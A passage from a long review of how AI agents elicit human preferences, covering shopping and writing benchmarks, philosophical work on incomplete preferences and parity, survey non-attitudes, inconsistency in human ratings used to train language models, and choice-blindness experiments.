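The agent's additions may have gaps too. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert had GPT-4o Mini write objectives for six decisions that professional analysts had already studied. Its median score for completeness was 2.75 on a seven-point scale, though the model was small and is now well out of date. Its two lists for evacuating large buildings, for example, left out the risk to rescuers. Keeney, who wrote the original analysis of that problem, still judged both lists "better than most individuals could create", so an incomplete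 list can still be useful to a director.

The lists also often included the same concern twice, once as an end and again as a means to it. This fault matters more once someone has to set weights. A list for self-driving cars, for example, included a short response time, which matters mainly because it makes the car safer. A person who gives weight to both safety and response time therefore counts safety twice.

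### Questions, examples and explanations

Noticing a consideration may not be enough to form a view on it. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can learn that treads vary in depth and still not know which depth to ask for. Saracay and colleagues built COPREF, a model of such users, to study what an agent has to do before these users can answer its questions.

Each simulated shopper has a target item, which fixes their preferences, and a preference state S_t, the set of features on which they have formed a preference by turn t of the conversation. The shopper starts with only a few, can talk only about those, and judges the agent's recommendations by them. A feature enters the preference state when the agent brings it up in the right way, and then stays there.

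The right way depends on the kind of feature, for which the researchers borrow three terms from information economics:

- A search feature, such as price, needs only a question.
- An experience feature needs examples, because the shopper can't say what they like until they see it.
- A credence feature needs an explanation. Few people can choose between viscose and lyocell, for instance, before someone tells them how the two fabrics differ.

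The study of 25 imaginary sweater purchases gives this scheme some support. When participants asked for examples of a feature, they then stated a preference 85% of the time, and after an explanation they did so 75% of the time. Apart from gender, no feature was the same kind for everyone, so an agent can't work from a fixed list of what needs explaining. However, the researchers counted any written preference as a success. Some participants may have been improvising, and some might have written something if the researchers had merely repeated the question.

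COSHOP, the benchmark built on this model, has 100 simulated shoppers each for clothes, films and books. Each shopper is based on a real customer, and the target is the last item that customer bought or rated highly. The agent talks to the shopper for up to five turns, searches the catalogue and recommends five items. The shopper picks the one that best fits their preference state, and the agent succeeds if that item is the target. The agent can fail because it never finds the target or because the shopper doesn't know enough to recognise it.

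Saracay and colleagues tested five models released in 2025 and early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time when it had to learn them in conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when questions could bring out a preference about every feature and 27.7% when some features needed examples or explanations. GPT-5.2 also had the best result in any domain, 56% on clothes. All five models asked questions and showed examples, but none explained technical features, even though their instructions summarized all three approaches.

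These scores are for the models of that period, and the COSHOP software package lists no results for later ones. By default, the package runs the simulated shoppers on a different language model from the one in the paper, so new scores might not be comparable with the old ones.

The benchmark's rules also cause part of the drop. A simulated shopper cannot answer a question about an experience feature, however sensible the question is. The benchmark also infers each feature's kind from purchase histories rather than by asking people what they find hard, which leads to some odd results. For all 100 simulated readers, a book's author is a credence feature, so the agent would have to give a technical explanation before the reader could have a view on it, though few real readers need one.

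One finding depends less on this sorting. The agents often described products only by features the shopper already knew about, leaving out what was new even when the products were suitable. When the researchers used fuller descriptions, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The clinic's agent would make the same mistake if it presented five schedules and gave only the average wait for each.

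### Simulated users who already have an answer

People who write or draw also find out what they want by looking at attempts. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains assistants to help with this by having them practise on simulated users whose wishes form a tree. At the top is a vague wish, such as a poem with an animal in it. Below it is a pet, and below that a cat. A user who knows only that they want an animal cannot ask for a cat, and asking them what kind of animal they want does not help. A draft about a dog may lead the user to realise that the animal should be a pet, and they can then discover that they want a cat. Users can also narrow down a wish by seeing what is wrong with a near miss. The assistant earns a point for each wish that the user discovers and loses up to one point for a long reply.

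Training on this reward worked better than instructions alone. In creative writing, one small model scored 39.0 out of 100 on discovery when instructed to help users discover their wishes, and 45.2 after training. The same instructions made another model slightly worse, because it mostly asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer.

The results with real people are less clear. Of the participants who wrote with the trained assistant, 84% rated the conversation at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained model. With 75 people in three groups, that difference is about one person. Some participants felt that the assistant had anticipated their thoughts, but someone who formed a preference from its suggestions might feel the same.

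To build the simulated user's tree, a language model lists the requirements that an existing story or drawing meets, then makes them more abstract step by step. The most specific wishes are therefore fixed before the conversation begins. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they model "discovery rather than construction". In their simulation, the assistant can only bring out wishes the user was already disposed to have. They note that real users may start with no direction, which would give the assistant more influence over what those users end up wanting.

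*ACCORD* (2026) comes closest to including trade-offs. Its simulated users shop or book travel, and they have four kinds of preference. Some are firm but unstated. Some are impossible to meet, so the user has to fall back on something else. Others are "triggered", appearing only when the agent mentions the relevant feature. The rest are soft, meaning the user will compromise on them. For example, a shopper for protein powder might be 4 out of 10 satisfied with a product that contains genetically modified ingredients.

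The models in this test were from 2025 or earlier, and the best of them met every preference in 29% of the shopping tasks. Triggered preferences were by far the hardest kind in shopping, with average scores between 0.09 and 0.30 out of 1, compared with 0.71 to 0.84 for firm preferences that the user hadn't mentioned. In the travel tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 did better on triggered preferences than on impossible ones, although the paper calls triggered preferences the hardest kind for every model in both domains.

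A low score on triggered preferences means that the agent left considerations unnoticed. The soft preferences do involve a weight, the 4 out of 10, but the benchmark's designers set it in advance. The agent only has to find out that the shopper is flexible. A director with a weight like that in mind could have told the agent which schedule to use.

All three benchmarks therefore measure help with discovery, in roughly the sense of Plott's discovered preference hypothesis. The user also faces no real conflict between preferences. In COSHOP, the target has every feature that the shopper prefers. The story or drawing behind a DiscoverLLM tree satisfies every wish in the tree, and *ACCORD* builds its tasks around products and bookings that meet all the user's preferences once the user has accepted any fallbacks. A simulated user who notices everything can recognise the right option, but the director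 would still have to choose, because neither schedule offers both a 12-day average and no very long waits.

### Testing help with a missing weight

A test of this kind of help would need options that conflict and participants who already understand the conflict. Researchers could describe both clinic schedules and check that participants can say who gains and who loses before the agent starts to help. Otherwise, any improvement might come from participants noticing the long waits for the first time.

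Scoring is the harder problem, since there is no target to compare the answer with. One solution is to vary the starting case. Half of the participants could begin with an easy case in which the average falls a lot and one patient waits slightly longer, and the other half with a case in which the average barely moves and one patient waits for months. Both groups would then work towards a weight for the same pair of schedules. If their weights still differed, the starting case would have decided part of the answer, much as the first price did in the noise experiments.

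Agreement between the groups would be a better sign, but an agent can also produce agreement by steering everyone towards its own view. The researchers would have to repeat the test with agents that lean in different directions and see whether the participants' weights shift to match. The scoring should also not penalise an agent for reporting that a participant has no weight yet. In COSHOP, a shopper who can't decide still has to pick one of the five items.

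Simulated users could make such a test cheaper, but they would have to start with a range of acceptable weights and no correct value hidden inside it. The designers would also need a rule for how a conversation narrows the range. Without data from real people, that rule would be a guess, and the benchmark would reward agents for fitting the guess. The rule also shouldn't guarantee that the range shrinks enough to settle the choice. A director who starts with a range of one to ten might think carefully and narrow it to between three and five, which still includes the break-even weight of 3.9.

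## Choices that stay unresolved after reflection

Suppose the clinic's director knows everything relevant about both schedules, thinks for a week, and can narrow the weight on the longest wait only to between three and five. The director sees no reason to narrow the range further, and therefore ranks neither A nor B above the other. If an agent insists on an answer, the director will still give one.

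### Four ways to rank neither schedule higher

The director could be indifferent, having compared the schedules and found them exactly equally good. If so, a forced answer of "B" breaks a tie, and "A" would have served the director equally well.

The director could also have a preference already but not know what it is, as in the discovery account. A forced "B" would then be a guess about that preference, and it could be wrong.

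If the director's preferences are incomplete, the director does not prefer A, does not prefer B, and is not indifferent between them, so there is no preference to guess. If the director is forced to choose and answers "B", that shows at most that the director did not prefer A.

In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) proposes a further possibility, that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Most philosophers assume this is impossible. Chang calls such things "on a par", as Mozart and Michelangelo may be in creativity. She thinks people can justify a choice only between comparable options, so parity would mean that they can still justify many hard choices. Standard decision theory doesn't treat parity as a separate relation. In its terms, a director who judges the schedules to be on a par has incomplete preferences,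 because the director neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If the director were forced to choose and answered "B", the director would have successfully compared the schedules, but the comparison would not have favoured B.

### The small-improvement argument

Indifference is the easiest of these to rule out. Suppose the agent finds schedule A+, under which every patient waits 17 days, one day less than under A. The small-improvement argument, which Chang traces to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa, then runs as follows:

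1. The director prefers neither A nor B.
2. The director prefers A+ to A.
3. The director does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If A and B were equally good in the director's eyes, A+ would beat B, because it beats something exactly as good as B.
5. So A and B are not equally good in the director's eyes.

The director's range of weights shows how all this can be true at once. Compared with A+, schedule B saves nineteen patients 143 days in total and adds 43 days to the twentieth's wait, so the break-even weight is 143 divided by 43, or about 3.3. B is better than both A and A+ at a weight of three, and worse than both at a weight of five. A+ is better than A at every weight, because every patient waits a day less under it.

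The economists Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, describe a model of this kind that Robert Aumann proposed in 1962. A person has a set of utility functions instead of one, and prefers an option only if it does better on all of them. The director prefers B to A, then, only if

162 − 42w > 0 for every weight w from 3 to 5.

The left side is positive (36) when w is 3 and negative (−48) when w is 5, so the director has no preference. A larger improvement, to a 16-day wait for everyone, would make the equal-wait schedule better than B at every weight in the range. If everyone waited 21 days, B would be better at every weight. Between about 16.4 and 20 days, the better schedule depends on the weight. An indifferent director would have a single tipping point instead of this range of waits.

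Preferring A+ to A needs little defence, but the claim that A+ would beat anything equal to A is more disputable because it assumes that preference and indifference are transitive. Raleigh (2023) points out in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring* that the argument cannot show that preferences are incomplete unless there is already a reason to give up completeness before transitivity. Someone could instead say that the director is indifferent between A and B, and between A+ and B, yet prefers A+ to A. This would be natural if the director could barely tell the schedules apart, but the schedules differ greatly in who waits and for how long.

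### Ignorance and vagueness

Another reply is that the director does rank A and B but cannot tell what the ranking is. Chang answers with the example of someone who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges that neither tastes better. This person would judge a slightly more fragrant tea better than the original tea but not better than the coffee. It is hard to say what they could be missing, since nobody else is better placed to know how the drinks taste to them.

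Chang accepts that people have less authority over most important comparisons. The example is an appointments committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive grounds for its verdict, so anyone who says that one candidate must be better, or that the two must be equal, should explain why careful people so often make the same mistake. That is a fair demand, though preference reversals show that people can be consistently wrong about what their own answers imply. In the director's case, a hidden ranking would require a hidden weight, or at least a narrower range lying entirely on one side of 3.9, and nothing the director has thought or done seems to supply either.

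The philosopher John Broome offers a different explanation in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, where he compares "better" with "redder". Some colours are definitely redder than a given orange, others definitely are not, and some are borderline. Broome treats a vague comparison as a bundle of precise ones and counts a statement as definitely true only if it is true on all of them. In the clinic, each weight from three to five gives one precise meaning of "better by the director's standards". B is better on some of these meanings and A is better on others. It is therefore not definitely true that neither schedule is better, so the small-improvement argument loses its initial premise. Aumann's model and Broome's can use the same weights. When different weights favour different options, Aumann concludes that the person has no preference, whereas on Broome's view it is indefinite which option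 is better.

An advantage of Broome's view is that it allows for degrees. As the equal wait rises from 17 days to 18 and then 19, B should look increasingly better, and the range of weights that favour B does widen, from 3–3.3 to 3–3.9 and then 3–4.4. If B were incomparable with all three schedules, it would have the same standing against each. Broome admits that this is not conclusive. He has also given up an earlier, stronger argument, which relied on a principle that the philosopher Luke Elson refuted.

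Chang replies that people can settle borderline cases by stipulation. If one person classes a man with thinning hair as bald and another does not, they have no real dispute, and either could have decided by tossing a coin. But two directors who adopted weights of three and five would disagree about how to treat patients, and could give each other reasons. This is a good objection to the view that the clinic's problem is about what "better" means, but a weaker one to the view that the director's own attitude is indefinite. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) treats this second view as a rival to incompleteness.

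The case for parity also requires showing that A and B are comparable. A schedule under which everyone waits 59 days is plainly worse than B, and shortening the wait one day at a time eventually gives A, at 18 days. Chang holds that such a small change cannot make two very different options incomparable if they were comparable before, which would mean that A is still comparable with B. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", just as the vagueness of "heap" lets one seem to prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap. Boot thinks the small-improvement argument supports incomparability rather than a fourth relation. Parity is therefore the least secure of the four possibilities. But even if Chang is right about it, the director's "B" would not reveal a preference for B.

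### Two swaps that lengthen every wait

A director without a ranking can make a series of reasonable-looking choices and end up worse off. Suppose the clinic is running A+. One week the agent suggests B, and the director, who does not prefer A+ to B, agrees. The next week A+ is no longer available, the agent suggests replacing B with A, and the director agrees again. Everyone now waits 18 days when they could have waited 17, which is worse at every weight the director might accept.

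Broome discusses the same pattern using Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student in occupied France who must choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French in Britain. In Broome's version, the student turns down a fairly safe journey, then accepts a more dangerous one the next day. If the comparisons are vague, he has definitely made a mistake, though it may be indefinite which choice it was. Likewise, in the clinic example, leaving A+ for B is a mistake at any weight above 3.3 and leaving B for A is a mistake at any weight below 3.9, so at least one of the swaps is a mistake whatever the weight.

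If neither option is better and vagueness is not the reason, Broome finds it much harder to say what went wrong. People tend to stick to their intentions, and on Chang's view a commitment can create a new reason to do so, but the student may reconsider or may never have committed.

The director's loss resembles that of the gambler who lost chips through inconsistent prices, but it is easier to excuse. Under the definition in *Money-Pump Arguments*, the person in a money-pump argument loses despite knowing in advance what decisions they would face, whereas the director did not know that A+ would disappear or that A would be offered. *There are no coherence theorems* adds that these arguments always rest on substantive assumptions, so the possibility of a loss does not by itself prove that incomplete preferences are irrational.

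A simple repair is to refuse any option that is worse than one already passed over. After swapping A+ for B, the director would turn down A. The director needs a record of earlier offers for this, but no trade-off weight. Another repair is to swap only for something one prefers to the current option, which would keep the clinic on A+. But if the clinic began with A and could reach A+ only through B, the director would refuse the first step and miss the improvement. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* looks for a rule that avoids both accepting sure losses and giving up sure gains.

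Such rules can also make a person without a ranking look as if they have one. A director who moves from A+ to B and then refuses A appears to prefer B to A, but the refusal depends on the earlier offer of A+. A director who had never been offered A+ might have accepted A.

In *Hard Choices* (1986), the philosopher Isaac Levi asked how someone can decide rationally while a conflict of values remains unresolved. For Levi, an option is admissible if it is best on at least one of the rankings the person has not ruled out. The person can then use a secondary consideration to choose among the admissible options, even though the original conflict remains. When A+, A and B are all available, A+ and B are admissible, but A is not, because A+ is above it on every ranking.

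Levi's test can exclude compromises. Suppose that under a third schedule, nineteen patients wait 14 days on average and the twentieth waits 40. This schedule beats A only at weights below about 3.5 and beats B only at weights above 4.3. The test excludes it because it is never the best of the three, even though neither A nor B beats it at every weight. A director who wanted a compromise might find that hard to accept. On Levi's account, a forced "B" may mean that B is best on one ranking the director takes seriously, while A is best on another.

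### Experiments that let people decline to rank

Nielsen and Rigotti tested whether people would admit to having no ranking. They asked 639 people to compare 50 pairs of gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them exactly the same, or say that they did not know. To encourage honesty, the researchers used each person's answers to estimate their tastes and then choose a gamble for them. They left out any comparison the person had answered with "I don't know".

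39% of participants said at least once that they did not know, but they gave this answer in only about 3% of comparisons. Most people can therefore rank most pairs of simple gambles. When the researchers hid some payoffs from another 200 people and wrote others as needlessly complicated formulas, 76% said at least once that they did not know. The clinic's schedules are also harder to compare than two simple gambles.

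Participants distinguished "I don't know" from "the same". When a gamble appeared alongside itself, 93% ranked the two the same, and fewer than 1% said they did not know. People mostly reported ties between similar gambles and uncertainty between very different ones. This gives some independent support for the view that a director torn between A and B is not simply indifferent.

When the researchers told other participants the exact odds, 37% still said at least once that they did not know, so uncertainty about the odds was not the main cause either. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people were mainly unsure of their tastes, in this case how much risk they wanted to take. If this is right, giving such people more information would often not help.

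The same participants also chose between the gambles in every pair without being able to declare a tie or say they did not know. Where they had previously stated a preference, they chose the other gamble 14% of the time. Forced choices violated transitivity 4.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the strict preferences people stated when they had all four options, or 3.3% when ties were included. People tended to switch more often on pairs where others more often said they did not know, with correlations of about 0.8.

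Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that switching reveals incomplete preferences that people are unaware of, which would mean that 98% of participants had some. That figure is probably too high, because one careless answer in 50 comparisons was enough to include a participant in it. Even when one gamble paid more whatever happened, participants preferred it only 89% of the time.

Nielsen and Rigotti describe an experiment with headsets in which 35% of participants paid a small fee at least once to put off their choice until the end of the session. According to *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), the behaviour of most people who deferred fits transitive but incomplete preferences better than it fits standard rational choice. Paying to wait is stronger evidence of real difficulty than ticking a box, but people may also pay because they expect to work out a preference they already have. There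 was some evidence that participants who had to choose became more consistent during the experiment without new information, which would fit that explanation.

Estimates of how many people have incomplete preferences vary widely with how researchers ask. In early studies that Nielsen and Rigotti review, about 10% of people were undecided when saying "I don't know" meant that the experimenter would choose for them. In a later study, participants could say they were unsure but still had to give an answer, and 87% reported being unsure at least once.

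Some experiments look for incomplete preferences in people's choices. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019) found that about half of its participants behaved consistently with one kind of incomplete preference. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) found choices that even flexible models of complete preferences could not explain, but attributed some deliberate randomising to indifference and hedging. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) let participants select several options at once. Models of stable preferences that allowed for indifference and incompleteness explained the choices of nearly 60% of participants well, and indifference was common. Some people who seem unable to rank two options may therefore like them equally.

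### Outcomes one cannot appraise and trade-offs one rejects

Sometimes a person cannot rank the options because they cannot know beforehand what one of them would be like. *Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, uses the example of having a first child. According to Paul, people cannot know what this will be like for them until it happens, and it may also change what they care about. They therefore cannot choose in the usual way, by imagining each outcome and judging how much they would value it. Paul suggests that they can instead decide whether they want to discover who they would become. A forced "yes" may express that wish, or a guess about what a future self will value. A patient choosing a life-changing treatment could be in this position, but the director is not, because other people will do the waiting.

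At other times people reject the trade-off itself. Psychologists call a value protected when a person says that no benefit could justify sacrificing it. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, describe this as an infinite trade-off weight. A director who would never let any patient wait 60 days therefore firmly prefers A to B, however much B shortened the average wait. The choice is hard when every option breaks such a rule, or when the director thinks it wrong even to weigh one patient's wait against another's.

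Protected values are often less absolute than they sound. Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about 13 acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest. The students called 57% of these unacceptable whatever the benefits. When pressed, they could think of an exception for about half of the acts they had ruled out, but changed their answer in only about 10% of cases. In a later experiment, asking people to think of exceptions reduced the share of protected values from 48% to 34%, while the share barely changed for values the researchers did not challenge. Many people evidently say "never" before thinking of a hard case, though many others keep that answer after thinking of one.

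The researchers also tested conflicts between protected values by asking 52 people to imagine being the US president and having to cut programmes such as famine relief or the protection of endangered species. When participants had wanted to protect both programmes in a pair, they said in 66% of cases that it would not be immoral to cut either one to spare the other. In 23% of cases, they said that such choices could always be avoided. In further experiments, people were less likely to treat a value as protected when the harm was smaller or less probable. A director who refuses to let one patient in twenty wait 60 days might accept that wait for one in two thousand.

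Someone who rejects the trade-off but is forced to answer may say "B" because they see it as the lesser wrong, or because they want to end the conversation. Their answer should not be read as a willingness to exchange long waits for short ones at some rate. *Choices and Preferences* describes the work of the decision researcher Robin Gregory, who tries to distinguish trade-offs that are merely difficult, where decision aids may help, from those that are truly taboo, where others must respect the person's refusal.

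## Telling a settled view from an improvised answer

"B, I suppose" sounds the same whether the director has a settled preference or has just made one up. Asking "Are you sure?" is unlikely to help, since people can be confident about a preference they formed a moment ago. The agent can ask further questions and compare the answers. If the director's reply changes when the agent asks again later or in different words, that is evidence against a settled preference. Survey researchers have long used this idea to find out how many people have real opinions about politics.

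### Voters who seemed to answer at random

Researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed the same American voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and the political scientist Philip Converse analysed their answers in a 1964 essay. On a typical policy question, only about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

The voters' 1956 and 1958 answers predicted their 1960 answers equally well. If people had simply been changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, because less time had passed. Converse concluded that the voters were a mixture of people with firm opinions, which never changed, and people who answered more or less at random.

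He tested this by asking whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. If he was right, anyone who switched sides between the first two interviews had no real opinion, so their second and third answers should be unrelated. Those who had not switched would include some people who had guessed the same side twice, and he calculated that the group's answers should correlate at 0.47. The actual correlations were 0.004 for the switchers and 0.49 for the others. By his estimate, fewer than one voter in five had a real opinion on the question. Other questions fitted the theory less well, apparently because a few people had really changed their minds.

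According to the biographical article *Philip Converse*, Converse used the term "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay for replies with no real opinion behind them. Badly written questions could also make answers unstable, but he found that people who had raised a topic themselves gave much steadier answers to the same questions about it.

He also considered whether some voters cared about the power and housing question but were evenly torn. He thought this absurd, because it would mean that almost everyone without a firm opinion was perfectly torn. But the clinic's director could quite plausibly be torn in this way. With a range of weights from three to five, the director could say "A" one week and "B" the next while caring a great deal about both groups of patients. To an observer, this director would look just like a voter who had never thought about housing.

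### Opinions on laws that never existed

Researchers can rule out a settled view by asking about something they made up. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop asked people whether the Public Affairs Act of 1975 should be repealed. There was no such act, but a third of respondents gave a firm opinion, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a University of Cincinnati news item. Bishop called these replies pseudo-opinions.

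*Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reports that the share of people giving an opinion on a nonexistent law fell to about one in ten when interviewers first offered them the chance to say they had no opinion. *Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) describes an experiment with three invented issues and concludes that much of the effect came from pressure to answer, created by the wording of the question and the way interviewers handled "don't know". The clinic's agent also creates some pressure when it asks "A or B?", and could reduce it by adding "or do you not have a view yet?" Some people without a view would still choose an option, as the remaining one in ten did in the survey. A busy director who does have a view might also say "no view yet" to end the conversation.

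Pseudo-opinions do follow patterns, however. Sturgis and Smith asked people in Britain about an invented Monetary Control Bill. People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on it, especially if the interviewer had asked about their interest first, while knowing more about politics made people less likely to give one, though this effect was weaker. The researchers think people guess what a bill is about and then answer in line with their party loyalties. If so, the reply reveals something about the person, but it can't be a view they already held about the bill.

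Someone who has just claimed to follow politics may feel obliged to have an opinion on a bill, and a clinic director may feel obliged to have one on waiting times. An agent that begins with "You know this clinic better than anyone" could easily add to that pressure.

### Four checks on a reply

Ghafouri and colleagues describe four ways to check whether a reply reflects a preference. They write a person's preference between two options as 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means no preference. A single reply isn't enough to tell which applies, because someone with no preference still answers 0 or 1 when asked. Asking two equivalent questions is more informative, because the replies should nearly always match if the person has a preference, but only about half the time if the person is choosing at random.

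The simplest check is to repeat the question later. Its main weakness is that people can remember their first answer and give it again. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore recommend putting at least twenty other items in between. Even then, a steady answer may have started out arbitrary, like the prices in the noise experiments.

Another check is to reword the question without changing the facts. The agent could describe schedule B first by its one long wait and later by the nineteen shorter ones. If the director switches, the wording probably influenced at least one of the answers. If the director doesn't switch, both wordings may still have influenced the answers in the same direction. Someone also has to judge whether the two versions are equivalent.

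Changing the order of the options identifies people who pick whichever comes first or last, but not people who go by the most striking fact, because a 12-day average is just as striking when it is listed second.

The remaining check is to ask a related question. Suppose the clinic also books scans for groups of ten patients. Under one plan, everyone waits 30 days, and under the other, nine patients wait 20 days and the tenth waits 50. The second plan saves the nine patients 90 days in total and adds 20 to the tenth patient's wait, so its break-even weight is 4.5. A director who prefers B over A has a weight below 3.9 and should also prefer the second plan. Choosing the first plan would not prove that either answer was improvised, because the director might reasonably worry more about delayed scans than delayed appointments. Consistent answers would not prove that both were settled either,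 since people can give coherent answers about invented bills by following their party every time.

All four checks can also miss someone who consistently answers a different question from the one intended. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, people rate how "helpful" a reply is, and some take the word to mean informative while others take it to mean emotionally supportive. The director might count a patient's wait from the doctor's referral, while the agent counts it from the day the patient phones. The agent would then misread the director's answers even though they were steady.

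### Ratings used to train AI models

Developers train many language models on human ratings. People score or compare replies, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the language model learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. This works best if the ratings reflect real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues used two public data sets to test whether they do. In PRISM, people chatted with language models and scored the replies. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100.

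The researchers used software to find pairs of similar items that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

Neither figure is a good estimate of how often people lack a preference. The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs count as similar, and a check in the paper's appendix with a much larger pool gave about 55%. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, four of which differ in meaning. For example, one pair matches a question about how a school records and shares grades with a question about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. A careful rater could well find the second more harmful, and the researchers expected this.

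The other three PluriHarms pairs are a fairer test because a researcher judged the two prompts in each pair equivalent. Here 16.7% of people's paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it. That rewording mostly lowered ratings, and the average across all raters fell from 80 to 65. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, 22% of people changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the changes largely cancelled out, leaving averages of 48 and 49. Only one researcher made the judgments of equivalence, though, and someone else might see a real difference between ignoring a reactor's alarms and suppressing its automatic shutdown.

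To find out what kinds of answers produced the inconsistencies, the researchers looked at PRISM ratings in which the same person had scored the same reply to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They found only 44 such cases and classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as mistakes in doing the task, and one as a real but unsettled opinion. In the clearest example of a non-attitude, someone rated a friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

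This classification depended largely on the topic. The researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it, and called every inconsistency over a greeting or thank-you a non-attitude. An inconsistency over a political or moral question usually counted as a constructed preference. The schedules raise a serious question, so by that standard a change in the director's answer would count as a constructed preference even if the director had picked a letter at random. The researchers acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences can look identical from outside. They examined only inconsistent ratings, so we can't tell from the 44 cases how common non-attitudes are among all ratings.

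Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's appendix describes panels of five raters and lists 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent half took part, and 11 when only the less consistent half did. It does not explain how these counts give 18.6%.

For this analysis, the researchers also measured inconsistency differently, by comparing how much a person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, with how much a random selection of that person's scores varied. A rater who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones on the same theme can therefore count as inconsistent, so the researchers may have removed some of the most discerning raters.

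One objection to this approach is that inconsistent raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items consistently, and that they varied with wording and topic. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't explain all the inconsistencies. But someone can pass an attention check and still give little thought to a greeting, and for a greeting it is hard to see how inattention differs from having no preference.

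Another objection is that statistical models of noisy ratings can already allow for unreliable raters and difficult items. The researchers accept that these models are often useful. They are willing to call it a weak preference, and train on it, when someone chooses one reply over another in 75% of contexts. But they argue that a noise model treats a non-attitude as an imprecise measurement of a preference that doesn't exist. This is a good reason to keep the categories separate, even if a model with enough parameters could fit the data. They also argue that the errors don't cancel out, since the less consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points lower for harm on average. That argument is weaker, because it relies on the measure that may penalise careful raters.

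### When people don't notice that their choice has changed

People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for the option they rejected. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005. They asked people to choose between faces, secretly swapped some of the choices, and asked people to explain their decisions. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed, confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

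The effect is smaller when people have stronger views. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that in later experiments on moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals. Some went on to defend the opposite of their original position.

False feedback can also change what people choose later. Wu cites one experiment in which swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and another in which secretly reversing their answers to a political survey shifted their voting intentions. An agent that mistakenly tells the director "You preferred A" might create a preference for A. This risk, like the deception involved, is a reason for an agent not to use a secret swap as a test.

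Wu tried a similar swap with ratings of AI replies. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies and chose the better one in each pair. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them why. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

The task mostly tested these people's memory, so it doesn't show that they had no preference. Because the page showed only one reply, with no A or B label, they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked a moment before. Someone could easily have had a good reason for a choice and then forgotten which text it applied to.

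The reasons people gave partly support this reading. Language models coded each explanation by which of the two replies it described, and Wu reports checking the results by hand.

| What the person wrote | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Said the reply was not the one they had chosen | 18 | 9.0% |
| Described the reply they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped reply | 42 | 21.0% |
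| Gave only vague praise | 71 | 35.5% |

In 69 of the 182 missed swaps, people still gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so some part of their judgment had survived the swap. But this doesn't show that the judgment was settled, because they might have formed it while reading the two replies and remembered it for a minute.

The 42 cases in which people described the swapped reply are more worrying. One participant chose one explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the one they had rejected as "specific and accurate" even though it contained factual errors. A fluent reason is poor evidence of a settled preference. These people may have had no preference, or a weak one that was easy to replace.

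Asking participants to compare the same pairs again would have been a more direct test, but Wu did not do this. Many choices may have been close, since participants agreed with the data set's existing labels only 56% of the time. Noticing a swap would not have shown that a participant had a settled view, because people can remember a choice they made at random.

### Stated priorities and rewarded replies

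Another way to check what people say they want is to compare it with what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM. In PRISM, 1,396 participants rated how important seven qualities of an AI's replies, such as safety and creativity, were to them, then scored 29,347 replies from 21 models.

The researchers first measured each quality from the text, for example by counting phrases of caution as a sign of safety. On average, people who gave a quality higher priority did not reward signs of it noticeably more than other people did. Length, which the survey had not mentioned, did affect scores. A reply one standard deviation longer scored about 5.6 points more, after allowing for other features and for which model wrote it.

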